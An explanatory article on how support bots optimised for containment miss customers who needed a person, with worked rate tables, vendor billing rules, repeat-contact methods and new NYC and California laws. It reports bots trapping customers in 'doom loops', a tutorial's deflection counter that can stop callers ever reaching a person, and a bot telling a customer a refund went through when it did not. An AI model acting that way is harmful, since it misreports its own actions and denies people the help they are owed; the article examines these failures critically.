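# Measuring missed escalations when support bots are optimized for deflection

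## What containment counts and what it leaves out

A customer-support bot is a program that deals with a company's customers, by text or voice, before an employee does and often instead of one. Companies run these bots in their contact centres, the departments that take customers' calls, chats and emails, and commonly judge a bot by how many of its conversations never reach an employee. This figure is easy to collect because any system that transfers conversations can also log the transfers. But the log doesn't distinguish a customer who got a refund from one who gave up, and some of those who gave up should have gone to a person. A conversation that stayed with the bot when it should have gone to a person is a missed escalation. People who build, sell and study support bots disagree about how to recognize missed escalations, and therefore about how many there are.

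### How a support bot works

Many older bots follow a script. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the chatbot company LivePerson, describes the usual way to write one. Customer-service staff lay out the steps of a conversation, the replies a customer can give at each step, and what the bot does next. The bot can get stuck if a customer gives a reply that nobody planned for.

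Newer bots run on large language models. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how to build one for a car insurer. The developer gives the model instructions, facts about the insurer's policies, a few sample conversations and a list of tools it may use. When a customer wants a quote, the bot asks for the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, then sends those details to a quoting tool. The insurer's own software calculates the premium, and the bot includes it in a reply. With other tools, a bot can reset a password or cancel an order.

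A support bot can answer, act, or hand the conversation to an employee. This handoff, also called an escalation, needs a trigger. *Auto311* (2023) describes an automated system for non-emergency calls with three triggers: uncertainty that remains after three clarifying questions, a caller's repeated request for a person, and signs of urgency. In a field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an algorithm monitored chats for frustration or scepticism, and employees could also step in before it was triggered. A conversation that sets off no trigger stays with the bot, whether or not the customer is making progress.

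A scheduled callback can count as an escalation or as an avoided one, depending on how "handing over" is defined. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a check that counts a promise of contact from an employee as an escalation, but not a phone number for the customer to ring. Microsoft suggests that companies building bots with its Copilot Studio software offer email support or a scheduled callback when staff are off duty or the queue is full, partly because this "improves the deflection rate".

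### Containment, deflection and resolution

A contained conversation begins with the bot and ends without reaching a human. The containment rate is the number of contained conversations divided by the number the bot began. The deflection rate is the share of would-be contacts with staff that self-service or a bot prevented, so it can include a customer who read a help page and never opened a chat. Companies define deflection differently. Microsoft gives the example of one organization that factors in abandoned sessions and another that looks only at escalations. The resolution rate is the share of conversations that a company counts as having solved the customer's problem, under a stated rule that varies a good deal between vendors. Only the resolution rate is meant to measure whether the customer got help.

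Contact centres inherited containment from the automated phone menus ("press 1 for billing") that preceded chatbots, known in the industry as interactive voice response. In *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, a patent filed in 2002, Peterson and Suhm (2005) calculated an "automation rate" for each task a menu could perform. This was the percentage of calls involving the task in which the menu actually performed it. They then multiplied that rate by the employee time each automated call saved. Measuring the benefit in staff time suited call centres, most of which, according to the patent, concentrated on keeping operating costs down, while callers disliked the menus.

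Companies have the same financial motive to contain requests with bots as they had with phone menus. Microsoft estimates that a call with a human costs roughly $5 to $10, while a bot session that resolves the request costs about 50 cents. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* cites Salesforce surveys in which the share of companies reporting on deflection rose from 36% in 2018 to 67% in 2022. There is much less academic work on containment because, according to Higgins and colleagues, most bots in research settings have no employees to escalate to, so there is no containment to measure.

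The US Postal Service's phone line is a well-documented example of what a containment rate can leave out. USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) reports that the line's rate rose from 62% in fiscal year 2018 to 78% in the first eight months of fiscal 2021, against a target of 80%. The Postal Service counted every call that did not reach an employee as contained, even if the caller hung up partway through the menu. Customers ended most of the contained calls. Many of them may have hung up after hearing the delivery date they wanted, but the Postal Service did not separate them from those who quit in frustration, and the inspectors concluded that it was overstating its rate. In a 2020 survey, nearly four in ten respondents had not resolved their issue in the system.

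A rising containment rate can be a good sign. Containment of package-tracking calls rose from 48% to 72% while the Postal Service was improving that part of the menu, and the share of respondents who were very or mostly satisfied rose from 44% to 57% in a year. The inspectors also approved of low containment for some specialist call types, where it was often below 5%, because those callers were reaching someone more likely to help.

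### The two-by-two table

Distinguishing good outcomes from bad ones requires knowing whether each conversation needed a person and whether it reached one. In a hypothetical example, a company's bot starts 10,000 conversations in a month and escalates 2,000 of them, of which 1,400 needed a person. Of the 8,000 it does not escalate, 600 also needed a person.

| | Stayed with the bot | Reached a person | Total |
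|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needed a person | 600 (missed escalations) | 1,400 (right escalations) | 2,000 |
| Did not need a person | 7,400 (rightly contained) | 600 (needless escalations) | 8,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

(The two 600s are a coincidence.) Containment is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. Three further rates come out of the table:

- Miss rate = missed escalations ÷ all conversations that needed a person = 600 ÷ 2,000 = 30%.
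- False omission rate = missed escalations ÷ all contained conversations = 600 ÷ 8,000 = 7.5%.
- Escalation precision = right escalations ÷ all escalations = 1,400 ÷ 2,000 = 70%.

The miss rate and the false omission rate have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. A manager who hears that 7.5% of contained conversations were misses (the false omission rate) may think the bot is doing well, even though 30% of the customers who needed a person didn't get one (the miss rate).

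The table counts late escalations, in which the handoff comes after a human could best have helped, as right escalations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* suggests that the delay matters. When the algorithm handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated, customers' ratings were 0.928 points lower and the retrial rate, which measures customers trying again, was 6 percentage points higher. Some of those chats may have been harder from the start.

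### What happens when containment rises

Now suppose the company adjusts the bot to escalate less. The next month, the bot receives another 10,000 conversations, of which 2,000 again need a person. It escalates only 1,200, and 960 of those need a person.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Containment rate | 80% | 88% |
| Escalation precision | 70% | 80% |
| Missed escalations | 600 | 1,040 |
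| Miss rate | 30% | 52% |
| False omission rate | 7.5% | 11.8% |

A dashboard that shows only the first two rows makes the bot look better, because more conversations stay automated and employees get fewer unnecessary handoffs. It omits the fact that more than half of the customers who need a person no longer reach one.

The second month had 800 fewer escalations than the first. Of those, 360 were needless handoffs that the company is right to eliminate, and 440 were for customers who needed a person and no longer reach one. At Microsoft's figure of $5 to $10 a call, the company saves about $4,000 to $8,000, and 55% of that saving comes from customers who needed a person.

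A jump of this size is realistic. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on a deployed support agent, reports an automation rate of 80.8% in the product test and weekly averages between 84.4% and 87.8% after launch. These rates don't show whether the agent missed more people.

A single accuracy score would also hide the problem. The check in *SCOPE* passes a conversation if the bot was right to escalate it or right to keep it. Across the invented company's traffic, the bot is right 88.0% of the time before the change and 87.2% after it, because the drop in needless handoffs almost offsets the near doubling of misses. A bot that never escalated anyone would score 80%.

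The containment rate and the share of conversations that need a person together set a minimum for missed escalations. If 2,000 conversations need a person and the bot hands over 1,200, at least 800 customers don't reach one, even if every handoff is correct. If a share *n* of conversations needs a person and containment is *c*, the miss rate is at least 1 − (1 − *c*)/*n* whenever *c* is above 1 − *n*. At 88% containment, with 20% of conversations needing a person, the miss rate is at least 40%.

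Anthropic recommends a deflection rate of 70–80% and an escalation accuracy of at least 95%, which it measures by comparing correctly escalated conversations with those that "should have been escalated but weren't". Its deflection rate counts only inquiries the bot handled successfully, and a log of transfers cannot show which those were. If a company instead counts every conversation that was not transferred as deflected, it can reach 80% deflection and 95% escalation accuracy only if no more than about 21% of its conversations need a person. If 30% do, the bot must miss at least a third of them. A containment target is therefore hard to defend without some estimate of the share of conversations that need a person, and few of the usual dashboard figures provide one.

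### Why the misses are hard to see

When the bot hands a conversation to an employee, the employee reads it and can tell whether it needed a person, so escalation precision is easy to compute. No employee is involved in a contained conversation, so nobody makes that judgment. The miss rate and the false omission rate both depend on the table's column of contained conversations, which nobody has reviewed.

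Suppose instead that the company had really improved its bot, so that only 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations needed a person. If the bot escalated 1,200 conversations, 960 of them correctly, it would miss 40. Containment would still be 88% and precision 80%, but the miss rate would be 4% instead of 52%. The company could not tell the two cases apart from the transfer log or the employees' verdicts.

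Customer surveys often have the same gap. AARP reports that automation handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls to the US Social Security Administration's national number in September 2025. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an average of 87% of callers who answered the post-call survey that fiscal year said their issue was resolved on first contact. But the agency did not offer the survey to callers who dealt only with the automated service. It collected feedback on automation through its website, mixed with comments on everything else.

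A customer who hangs up on a bot may be frustrated or may have a bad connection. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011), a study of an experimental AT&T call-routing system, allowed for both explanations. In that field trial, unlike in ordinary contact centres, a human agent monitored every call and could take it over. Doing this at full scale would use up the labour that the bot is meant to save. Lazzaro (2023), in *why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, an article for the bot vendor Ada, repeats an estimate by another vendor, Simplr, that in up to 20% of contained tickets the customer dropped off because the bot was no help. Both companies had reason to criticise containment rate, and an employee could not always have helped the customers who left unhelped. For a better estimate, a company has to read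 a sample of its contained conversations or find a trustworthy substitute for reading them.

### Five views of who needed a person

A reader of those conversations would still need a rule for deciding which ones should have gone to a human, and people who work on the problem use five. The most convenient is to assume that a customer who leaves and does not return about the same issue got the help they came for. Others count every refused request for a person as a miss. Quality-assurance teams tend to prefer having trained reviewers read the conversation and decide who needed a person. Under a fourth rule, the bot should hand over whenever its likely errors would cost more than an employee's time. Under the most demanding rule, a conversation needed a person only if a person would have done better with it, so only a comparison with human handling can reveal a miss.

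## The view that a customer who leaves and does not return was helped

This rule requires less of a company than the other four do. If a customer asks the bot when a parcel will arrive, reads the date and closes the window, the company counts the conversation as a success. A missed escalation is a contained conversation after which the customer returns about the same issue, so a company can estimate its misses by counting these returns.

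### Why companies count silence as success

In every conversation, a company can record whether the customer stopped replying, even if that customer would never answer a survey, and doing so costs nothing. People who have their answer also tend to leave without saying so. bosbeest's *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025) is a long forum discussion among users of Fin, the software company Intercom's support bot. One participant was pleased to have raised the rate at which customers confirmed a solution from 15% to almost 30%. It would be odd to treat all the other conversations as failures.

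Many customers never needed an employee. Aleksei O, who has run Fin and now sets it up for other companies, made this point in a reply to evidueMaker's *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). In Aleksei O's experience of busy software companies, more than half of support cases were user errors or came from people who hadn't read the documentation. A help article is often enough for them. In the previous section's hypothetical company, anyone who assumed that all 8,000 contained customers were fine would be right about 92.5% of them but would miss all 600 who needed a person.

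Counting a customer's silence as a resolution also suits the several vendors that charge for each resolution, because they need a rule that buyer and seller can both check against the same log. An employee's opinion would be a poor substitute because the employee works for the buyer, which pays the charge. According to bosbeest, Intercom worried that a company could avoid the charge by having staff step in after every correct answer, before the customer could confirm it.

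Some evidence from users supports the assumption. In the thread that evidueMaker started, a user whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month reported doing "a few audits" of Fin's resolutions. Typically, only a handful involved a customer who was still struggling. In those cases, Fin had nearly always given a good answer that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked. The user didn't say how many conversations the audits covered, so it's hard to turn "a handful" into a rate. An employee might also have been able to help the customers who couldn't follow correct instructions. Some of these customers seem to have thought so, because they came back on another channel and immediately escalated.

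### How Intercom counts a resolution

Intercom has made the assumption into a billing rule, which Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, explains to the companies that pay for Fin:

1. Fin has to answer a question. A reply to a greeting doesn't count.
2. The customer either says the answer helped (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an assumed resolution).
3. Intercom charges $0.99, at most once per conversation.
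4. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

Intercom waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution, according to Fin's pricing page for companies that use another vendor's helpdesk software. An Intercom support engineer gave the same figure on the forum in 2025.

Intercom also charges $0.99 for some conversations that do reach a person. A company can write a "Procedure", a set of steps for Fin to carry out, that ends in a handoff. For example, Fin might gather the facts of a disputed payment and update the records before an employee confirms the result. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that the charge is justified because full automation isn't always appropriate and Fin has still saved the employee time. Other escalations remain free, including those that follow a customer's request for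 a person. The number of charges on an Intercom invoice therefore isn't a reliable count of contained conversations.

Intercom's answers to frequent questions explain how it bills when a customer leaves frustrated with an answer from Fin, its support bot, and when a customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question. Suppose a customer reports a double charge, gets a general article about billing, and leaves frustrated. Because Fin gave an answer and the customer asked for nothing more, Intercom records an assumed resolution and charges for it. If Fin had instead asked which charge was wrong and the customer had left then, Intercom would have recorded an abandoned conversation and charged nothing. The customer's problem is unsolved in both cases. Fin does escalate for free when it detects frustration, and Intercom advises companies to add escalation rules for this, but these measures only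 help customers who show their frustration before they leave.

In the other case, the customer asks for a person, but the company has set Fin to collect information before a transfer. Fin asks for something like an order number, and the customer stops replying. Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Sher describes this exception in an answer about employees who join a conversation, but it seems to conflict with a general statement on the same page that Intercom doesn't bill when a customer explicitly asks for a human. The exception doesn't apply to Fin on other vendors' helpdesks, where a conversation counts as unresolved if the customer has asked for a person.

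The rule can also credit Fin with an employee's work. If an employee sees a wrong answer and steps in before the customer asks for help, Intercom counts a resolution. At an event in May 2025, the company said it would stop billing for these conversations, but about two weeks later it told users the announcement had been a mistake. Counting these conversations as resolutions doesn't hide a missed escalation, since the customer did reach someone, but it means that an Intercom "resolution" isn't always a contained conversation.

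### How Zendesk counts a resolution

Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, waits longer and adds a check. Under a rule it introduced on 18 May 2026, the customer must stay quiet for 72 hours. A language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the bot satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk bills for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions".

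Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*, reported the same 72-hour wait and AI check on 30 November. Zendesk charges $1.50 for each resolution a company commits to in advance and $2 for each one beyond that. It has also begun offering a plan that starts at $0.99 for an issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both", so a charge under that plan won't show whether the customer reached a person.

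The AI check is an improvement on relying on silence alone. Marshall (2025) gave Zendesk's reasons for it in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*. In one of Marshall's examples, a customer reports a double charge, the bot replies "Let me look into that", and the chat times out. Some vendors would count that as resolved. Zendesk's own rule was looser in 2024. It had the AI confirm that the bot's response was relevant, and a relevant response can easily leave a problem unsolved.

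| What the customer does | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves frustrated after an answer | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Charge only if the AI check passes after 72 hours |
| Asks for a person, then ignores a request for details | Can count as a resolution, $0.99 | No resolution |
| Returns to the same conversation | Intercom deducts the charge | No resolution if the return comes within 72 hours |
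| Gets help from an employee who steps in unasked | Can count as a resolution, $0.99 | No resolution |

Zendesk applies a stricter standard when it bills customers than when it reports their resolution rate. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the automated resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 550 are verified resolutions, 150 are contained, 200 go to an employee and 100 are only small talk. With no change in the bot's behavior, the company's rate is 55% under the old formula and 70% under the new one.

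Those 150 conversations are a good place to start looking for missed escalations, because the customers stopped replying and Zendesk's own check could not confirm that they had got help. The conversations that pass need some checking too, since an AI's verdict may be wrong.

### How much silence moves the rate

Jovanović's *The AI resolution rate gap* shows how much a resolution rate can depend on how silent departures are counted. Jovanović, who works for Outlearn, a small competitor of both companies, sorted all 29,003 conversations that Outlearn's bot handled between October 2025 and August 2026. The bot closed 45.9% of them without a human, which Outlearn reports as its resolution rate, and handed over 5.7%. In the remaining 48.4%, the visitor abandoned the chat or read an answer and left. If Outlearn counted every one of these silent departures as a success, it could report a rate of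 94.3%.

Outlearn has an interest in making its competitors' figures look inflated, and its own count doesn't prove success either. Still, 48.4% of its customers left no sign of whether they had got what they came for, and the missed escalations among them could be few or many. Jovanović also found that ten of twelve vendors published a resolution rate, but only Intercom, Zendesk and Help Scout defined a resolution.

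The resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. In July 2026, Intercom stopped counting those in which Fin never had a chance to answer, for example because a company's rules sent the topic straight to staff. In Intercom's example, Fin was active in 750 conversations, had a chance to answer 500 and resolved 250. The change raises its resolution rate from 33% to 50%, but the number of customers helped stays the same. Intercom gave Fin's average rate as 67% in March 2026, and Jovanović found the company advertising 76% in September. Some of that increase could come from the new denominator, though Fin may well have improved too.

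### What other users found when they checked

Other users have been much less satisfied than the one with 2,000 conversations a month. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets at a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks. Fin took part in 40 tickets, and Intercom reported that it resolved 16 (40%). By bosbeest's reading, Fin hadn't solved 9 of those 16 at all, which leaves 7 resolutions out of 40, or 17.5% (bosbeest wrote 12.5%).

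Zendesk's users made similar complaints when it moved to charging per resolution. In the replies to Shawna11's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), one user found that about 60% of the "automated resolutions" were customers who had simply left the conversation. Another thought that only 10% were really resolved. Both were describing the first version of the rule for counting resolutions, and Zendesk was already fixing some of its errors, such as counting conversations that ended with the bot failing to understand the request.

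These audits are less contradictory than they look, partly because the companies' customers need different kinds of help. bosbeest's customers contact support when equipment breaks down while visitors are queuing, and a bot can't detect that a server has crashed. A bot should do far better at a software company whose customers mostly haven't read the manual. People with a complaint about billing are also more likely to post their figures. None of these users counted missed escalations. Much of bosbeest's complaint was about employees who had stepped in, so many of those 9 customers probably reached a person.

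The audits show that assuming a silent customer was helped can be nearly always right at one company and wrong more than half the time at another. A company therefore can't rely on another company's error rate and has to check its own conversations. The easiest way is to see which customers came back.

### Tracking customers who come back

Intercom's deduction applies only when a customer returns to the same conversation. Someone who reads Fin's answer, gives up on it and sends an email three days later has started a new conversation, and the original still counts as resolved. Zendesk also missed such returns, at least before its May 2026 change. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* explains that one person's visits over several channels, browsers or devices count as separate interactions.

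A company can find these customers by combining its records. A user in evidueMaker's thread described the procedure in November 2026:

1. Export the conversations that the bot resolved, with the customer's email address or account number and the time of the resolution.
2. Export contacts from every other channel, such as phone, email and other chat tools.
3. Put the identifiers in one format, so that a capital letter in an email address or a country code doesn't prevent a match.
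4. Match on the customer, and flag anyone who made contact on another channel within 72 hours of the resolution. Repeat with seven days to see how the number changes.
5. Read a sample of the flagged contacts and mark each one as the same issue or a new one.

Adding returns on the bot's own channel gives the full repeat-contact rate. Contacts have to be matched by customer because a conversation's ID doesn't carry over to another channel, and this is a problem for companies with anonymous users. One of the Zendesk customers who complained in 2024 said all of its users were anonymous. Matching can also miss people who write from one address and phone from a number the company doesn't have on file, or who ask a relative to call.

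Neither window is right for every problem. Marshall mentions a bot that answers a refund question by telling the customer that refunds take 5–7 business days. A customer who believes this has no reason to complain within the 72-hour window, and seven business days always run past a seven-day window. A longer window would catch the late complaint, but also more customers with unrelated questions. A company could reasonably use a few days for password resets and several weeks for refunds.

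### How often customers return

evidueMaker asked whether anyone had measured how often customers return on another channel, and said that even knowing whether it was 2% or 20% would help. The thread drew eleven replies, and none of them gave a figure.

Better data come from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, which reports a randomized test of an older scripted bot against a new AI agent. Both answered questions about a referral program. The old bot contained 63.3% of conversations, against the new agent's 80.8%. Repeat contact was as follows:

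| Time since the conversation | Old bot | New agent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | 3.7 |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | 5.2 |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | 2.9 |

The result counts in favour of the new agent. If it had raised containment simply by wearing customers down, more of them would probably have come back, but fewer did. Repeat contact is also a good measure here, because random assignment gave the two bots similar customers, and unrelated questions should inflate both rates about equally.

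The choice of window affects the result, though. Extending the window from 48 hours to five days raised the rate by 10.9 points for the new agent and 8.6 for the old bot, which cut the new agent's advantage almost in half. Only 55% of the new agent's five-day returns came in the first 24 hours, which is how long Intercom waits before it assumes a resolution.

A repeat-contact rate of 40% doesn't mean the agent failed 40% of its customers. People in a referral program may have several friends to ask about, and some returning customers may have spoken to an operator the first time. Without a check that repeat contacts are about the same issue, the figures are better for comparing two bots than for estimating how many people either one failed.

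### What returns miss and what they wrongly flag

A return is weaker evidence than it seems. Level AI, which sells software for analysing customer conversations, found that customers returned at 2.3 times the usual rate when the first email hadn't resolved their issue. This vendor figure covers email, but it gives a rough idea of how much more likely an unhelped customer is to return.

Suppose that 20% of the hypothetical company's contained customers who did not need a person come back within the window, for any reason. At 2.3 times that rate, 46% of those who did need one come back.

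| | Came back | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Needed a person | 276 | 324 | 600 |
| Did not need a person | 1,480 | 5,920 | 7,400 |
| Total | 1,756 | 6,244 | 8,000 |

Only 16% of the customers who came back were missed escalations. Of those who didn't return, 5.2% were, compared with 7.5% of all contained customers. So a customer not returning should make the company only slightly more confident that it helped them. More than half of the missed escalations were among customers who didn't return, whom this view counts as helped.

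The same-issue check improves the measure. If it removes three quarters of the 1,480 returns by customers who did not need a person, because those returns were about new questions, and keeps all 276 misses, 646 flagged conversations remain. The company then reports that 8.1% of contained customers came back with the same issue. This is close to the true share of misses, 7.5%, only because the 370 remaining false alarms happen to roughly offset the 324 misses the company never saw.

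Some of those false alarms may come from customers who write again to ask about a refund that is on schedule. Others come from customers who try again for a better answer, like those in the 2,000-a-month audits who didn't like what Fin had correctly told them and probably wouldn't have liked an employee's answer either.

The missed escalations that never show up are more worrying, and some of these customers have given up. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. A company that looks only for returns to the bot is therefore likely to miss many unhappy customers. Others leave the company altogether. According to EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty*, 40% of customers who are blocked from human help will abandon the interaction or take their business elsewhere.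 People don't always do what they say they would do in a survey, but even a fraction of that 40% would be a lot of missed escalations that the company doesn't see.

This makes repeat contact a risky target. Suppose the company's bot becomes so tiresome that only 23% of the customers who need a person come back, half as many as before. Flagged conversations fall from 646 to 508, and the same-issue return rate falls from 8.1% to 6.4%. The return rate has improved, but the company still has 600 missed escalations and its customers are worse off. A fall in repeat contact is a good sign only if the company has another reason to think unhelped customers are still coming back.

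### Satisfaction surveys

A survey can reach some of the people who give up, since a customer who never intends to come back may still leave a one-star rating. But most customers don't answer. In 2024, one Zendesk user faced a bill for about 2,100 resolutions in a month, and customers had confirmed that the response solved their problem in 401 of them. The other 1,700 or so included both satisfied and unsatisfied customers, and there was no way to tell from the confirmations how many there were of each.

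Non-response distorts survey results most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the hypothetical company, which failed 7.5% of its 8,000 contained customers, asks all of them whether they got the help they needed, and everyone who answers does so correctly. If 15% of the helped customers respond but only 5% of the missed ones do, the company receives 1,140 answers, of which 30 are complaints, and concludes that it failed 2.6% of its customers. If anger instead leads 40% of the missed customers to respond, the estimate is 17.8%.

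More answers from the same kinds of people won't fix this. With 1,140 answers and 30 complaints, the share of unhelped customers could be from 0.4%, if everyone who ignored the survey was helped, to 86%, if none of them were. A company can narrow the range by phoning a random sample of those who didn't respond, which takes staff time. It can also check whether the people who ignored the survey came back more often than those who answered it.

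Even a complete set of answers would measure something slightly different from missed escalations. A customer may give a low score because the company refused a refund that an employee would also have refused. Another may give a high score because the bot was polite and quick, and only later discover that its answer was wrong.

That last customer is the hardest to find. Another user in evidueMaker's thread pointed out that a bot can tell a customer a refund is on its way when the refund never went through. The customer leaves happy, gives a good rating and has no reason to return until well after the window has closed. An AI check of the conversation could easily pass it too, because the text looks fine. The user suggested taking the resolved conversations in which the bot reported an action, such as a refund or a cancellation, and looking for that action in the billing records.

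## The view that every refused request for a person is a miss

Some customers tell the bot that they want a person, which is clearer evidence than silence. Consumer advocates and some regulators and legislators think a company should honour that request whatever it thinks of the reason. On this view, a contained conversation is a missed escalation if the customer asked for a person and didn't get one. A reviewer can find the request in the transcript and check whether an employee joined, without guessing what the customer wanted or waiting a week to see who comes back.

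One argument for this view is that customers know what is at stake for them and the bot lacks that information. A late refund may inconvenience one customer and leave another unable to pay rent, yet their chats can look the same. The office of California Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur warned of serious consequences for customers who can't reach a person about housing, utilities, health care or travel (*Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces Right to Human Customer Service Act*, 2026).

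A company is also a poor judge of whether a request was justified, because it pays for the employee's time if it was. Samuel Levine, who heads New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, thinks companies have taken advantage of this. "Companies have hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints," he told reporters at a briefing covered in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026).

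### New York City's proposed rule

Levine held the briefing on 20 October 2026 to announce a proposed rule on automated customer service. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), a business would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, notes that this duty covers phone menus as well as chatbots. The rule would apply to any company that does business in the city, wherever it has its offices.

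Under the draft, the city would presume that a business is breaking the rule if it runs an automated system and offers no route to a person. The presumption is rebuttable, so the business can try to prove otherwise but has the burden of proof. The draft does not order every business to put customers through.

The route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can instead publish its staff's working hours, offer live chat, take a message and promise a callback within a stated time, or give the customer an email address, an online form, or a number to ring or to text.

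These alternatives make the proposal looser than the strict form of the advocates' view. If a customer asks for a person at nine in the evening and gets an email address, a strict count would record a miss because the customer hasn't reached anyone, but the business may well have complied with the proposal.

The draft also covers customers who never ask for a person. A business that promises customer service would commit a deceptive and unconscionable practice if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. At least once a year, it would have to count the interactions resolved without a transfer, and those involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count measures repeat contact, but it misses customers who return after more than 72 hours.

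Fines would start at $525 for a first violation and reach $3,500 for the third. Violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. At Microsoft's estimate of $5 to $10 a call, $525 pays for about 50 to 100 calls with an employee. How much the fines would deter a large company therefore depends on whether the city counts each refused customer as a separate violation.

The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, two days before its public hearing, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The department must currently complete a rulemaking before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable. Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then get a transition period.

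### California's law and the federal report

The city's administration called its proposal the first of its kind in the country, but California's governor had signed a similar law three weeks earlier. California Legislature's *AB 1609* (2026) forbids a large private business to present a customer-service chatbot as a human. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In*, another law firm's summary, explains the part about access to a person, which differs from New York's:

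| | New York City (proposed) | California (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Any that do business in the city | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| How customers ask | A single step, such as pressing 0 | A feature on the company's website, during business hours |
| How soon they reach someone | After an estimated wait | Within 15 minutes, if a good-faith effort succeeds |
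| What else the business can offer | One of seven alternatives | An appointment within one business day |
| Penalty | $525 to $3,500, plus restitution | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |

The information on California's penalties comes from Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. That report says companies "must" meet a request within 15 minutes or schedule it, while Frankfurt Kurnit describes only a good-faith effort. The difference matters for measuring compliance because an outsider can time a call but can't easily tell whether a company that took 40 minutes made a good-faith effort.

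Zbur's first version gave companies five minutes. The libertarian Reason Foundation objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that this was too rigid and that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the June version in a letter that predicted large compliance costs and possibly worse service. Service could get worse if many more customers ask for a person and the company doesn't hire more staff, because the customers who most need a person would wait longer.

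Supporters of the law have interests too. A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, according to *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), another release from Zbur's office. The union represents customer-service workers, whose jobs are safer if companies have to keep offering human service.

Both measures follow several years of complaints about banks. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that deficient chatbots that block access to live support can lead to violations of the law. The bureau said that firms had introduced chatbots largely to reduce the cost of human agents. It also described customers stuck in "doom loops" of repetitive, unhelpful text, "without an offramp to a human customer service representative" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law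 Monitor, *CFPB Warns About Risks of Chatbot Use in Consumer Finance*, 2023).

The bureau then planned a rule against doom loops. Consumer Reports sent it a memo that recommended stronger customer service standards and described the trouble people have with chatbots and phone menus. The 2024 plan was to let customers reach a person by pressing one button, but the bureau never wrote the rule.

Complaints continued in March 2026, when an advocacy group told the bureau that customers of the credit-card company Bilt were alleging loops and dead ends in its AI customer service, according to Protect Borrowers' *Following Reports of Bilt Card 2.0 Meltdown* (2026). Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that New York City cited research by the same group and Columbia Law School when it proposed its rule. Complaints are good evidence that doom loops exist, but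 they don't measure the share of customers who end up in one.

### How a bot deflects a request

A bot can resist a request for a person without ever refusing it. Vonage's *Boosting Chatbot ROI* (2024), a tutorial that Deutsche Telekom also carries on its site for developers, teaches a technique it calls "human agent request deflection". Its example is a phone bot for a pizza shop:

1. The bot asks what the caller wants and sorts the answer into a category, such as placing an order, finding a shop or speaking to an employee.
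2. A counter starts at zero. If the caller asks for an employee while the counter is below two, the bot adds one to it, suggests that it can help, and asks again what the caller wants.
3. If the caller asks a third time in a row, the bot puts the call through.
4. Once a caller has finished another task, such as ordering a pizza, the bot sets the counter to two. That caller gets through on the first request.
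5. If the caller says something vague, such as "help" or "pizza question", the bot asks for more detail and sets the counter to one. The caller then faces one nudge instead of two.

The last step is supposed to reward callers for trying, but the bot sets the counter to one even if it was already at two. Someone who asks for an agent twice, says "help", asks again, says "help" again and keeps alternating will never get through. A developer who followed the tutorial exactly would have built this loop, probably without meaning to.

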